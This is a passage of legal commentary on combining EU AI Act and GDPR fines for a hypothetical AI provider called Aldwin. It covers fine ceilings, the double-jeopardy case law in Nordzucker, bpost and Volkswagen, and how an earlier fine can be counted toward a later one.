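The recitals alone do not bind the AI Office, but Article 99(7) does when the Office fines Aldwin over the chatbot. That paragraph requires authorities to consider fines that others have already imposed under other laws for "the same activity or omission" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The Omnibus extended it to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Fines for general-purpose models fall under Article 101, which the Omnibus did not change. Article 101 requires the Commission to respect proportionality but does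 not mention fines under other laws, so Aldwin would have to rely mainly on the Charter.

### The ceilings for a company with a turnover of €10 billion

Suppose Aldwin's worldwide turnover has grown to €10 billion. Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*). The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent or €20 million, again whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, such as processing data without a legal basis.

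| Law | Ceiling | Maximum fine for Aldwin |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | €300 million |
| GDPR, gravest breaches | 4% of turnover | €400 million |
| Both | 7% of turnover | €700 million |

The AI Act's highest ceiling, for banned practices such as harmful manipulation, is also 7 per cent. Aldwin could therefore pay as much for a defective copyright policy and a missing legal basis together as for a banned practice. Actual fines are usually far below the ceilings.

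If linked processing operations breach several GDPR provisions, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. No such cap applies to combined fines under the GDPR and the AI Act.

### Whether one training run gives rise to one set of facts

A court would compare the facts each authority relied on and the period each decision covers. The outcome for Aldwin depends on what it did wrong.

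Aldwin scraped forum posts without a legal basis, then put the model on the market without publishing a summary of the training content. The Irish authority would punish the scraping, and the AI Office would punish the failure to publish. Both concern the same training data, but they are separate events, so Article 50 of the EU Charter does not apply.

Aldwin's crawler copied forums whose robots.txt files blocked it. The AI Office fines Aldwin for having a copyright policy that did not work, and the Irish data protection authority fines it for collecting the forum users' data. Aldwin has a good argument that both fines punish the same crawl. The AI Office could reply that the duty to have a policy begins only when a provider sells the model, so its case concerns a later period. That reply is convincing only if the office has evidence of a poor policy beyond the crawl logs.

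Suppose that in 2028 Aldwin tests its applicant-ranking program for bias and then fails to delete the applicants' health data. The company has broken both the GDPR and the AI Act's data rules by a single omission.

Where the facts are the same, the aims of the laws matter again. Copyright law and data protection law protect different interests, so two fines for the crawl could be justified. But the AI Act's rule on deleting health data protects the applicants' data, as the GDPR does. A second fine for failing to delete that data comes close to the duplication that the Court ruled out in *Nordzucker*. The AI Office should leave that fine to the Irish authority and only order Aldwin to correct its testing.

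The condition that coordination be foreseeable is harder to meet for models than for AI systems, because the duty to cooperate in Article 77 of the AI Act probably does not extend to models. For models, the duty to coordinate comes from the general treaty duty of sincere cooperation and the ruling in *Meta*, and Aldwin could argue that these do not amount to a clear and precise rule. The office could reply, plausibly, that any competent lawyer would have expected it to consult, but a written procedure agreed with the EDPB would be a much better answer.

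### Which decision counts as final

Tielemans points out that when proceedings run in parallel, neither has produced a final decision that could block the other. The Volkswagen case, reported by Agence Europe, partly resolves this problem. Italy's competition authority fined the company €5 million in 2016 for selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and a German prosecutor fined it €1 billion in 2018. Volkswagen paid the German fine and gave up its right to challenge it, so that fine became final while the Italian case was still in court. The Court held that the principle could then apply to the Italian fine, although that fine had come first.

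A company fined by two authorities can thus influence which one has to justify its fine. If Aldwin accepted the Irish authority's fine and appealed only against the AI Office's, the Irish decision would become final, and the AI Office would have to show that it had met the conditions in *bpost*.

For the principle to apply, the first decision also has to deal with the merits. In *Nordzucker* the Austrian authority sought only a declaration that Nordzucker, which had reported the cartel, had broken the law. The principle covered those proceedings even though the authority sought no fine. If Aldwin ended an AI Office investigation by offering binding commitments, the AI Office would not decide whether Aldwin had broken the law, so the Irish authority could probably still fine it.

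### How to count an earlier fine

Suppose the Irish authority has fined Aldwin €250 million over the blocked forums and the decision is final. The AI Office would have fined Aldwin €200 million if nobody else had acted. The Court requires the office to take the Irish fine into account but gives no formula.

| What the AI Office does | Its own fine | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the Irish fine | €200 million | €450 million |
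| Deducts the Irish fine in full | None | €250 million |
| Deducts only the part that punishes the same wrong | €80 million | €330 million |

The office may not ignore the Irish fine if the facts are identical. A full deduction would be lawful, but it would leave the harm to copyright holders unpunished. The last method requires the office to estimate how much of its €200 million is for disregarding users' expectations, which the Irish authority has already punished. If that is €120 million, €80 million remains. This method fits the Court's requirement best, because the office considers the total and still gives each law some weight. The estimate is partly guesswork, so the office should explain it in the decision. The Court of Justice can then check it and change the amount.

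If an authority takes another fine into account before that fine is final, the company may benefit from a penalty it ends up not owing. This happened when Belgium's competition authority took into account the postal regulator's €2.3 million fine on bpost, which a court later annulled. Recital 32 avoids the problem by referring only to final decisions. But this means Aldwin may have to pay the AI Office in full while its appeal against the Irish fine continues for years.

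### Should each law have its own fine?

The case for separate fines is that each law protects something different. The legal basis requirement protects the people whose forum posts Aldwin copied, and the copyright policy requirement protects the photographer, so a fine for breaching one does nothing for the people the other protects. De Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, defend overlapping enforcement more generally. They cite studies that call weak enforcement the GDPR's Achilles' heel, and they see overlap as a chance to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights.

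The counterargument is that Aldwin pays both fines out of one budget, even if the authorities pursue different aims, and that Article 50 protects the person who is punished. Hajduk (2023) himself warned in *AI Act and GDPR* that enforcing the two laws in parallel risks double jeopardy and different readings of the same issue. He noted that companies have to follow every authority's position, since any of them may impose a fine.

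De Hert and Hajduk argue more convincingly for letting two authorities act than for letting each impose a full fine. If the Irish authority is slow, it helps that the AI Office can act, but that case involves only one fine. If both act in time, the second fine needs to punish only what the first did not cover.

American law gives Aldwin less protection. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy covers only criminal punishment, and in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that civil penalties against bankers did not prevent their later prosecution. State and federal governments may also punish the same act separately. California and New York could therefore both penalise Aldwin for failing to report the same incident, without consulting each other.

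### No AI Act case so far

No court is known to have ruled on combining a fine under the AI Act with a fine under another law. The AI Office has had the power to fine model providers for only four months.

In the nearest case, several authorities applied the same law, the GDPR. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine for the police. It had no establishment in the EU, so no data protection authority took the lead. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands announced a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. Each authority acted for people in its own country, so under *Nordzucker* the fines probably concern different facts. Clearview has mainly argued that the GDPR does not apply to it, and no EU court is known to have decided whether its scraping was a single offence.
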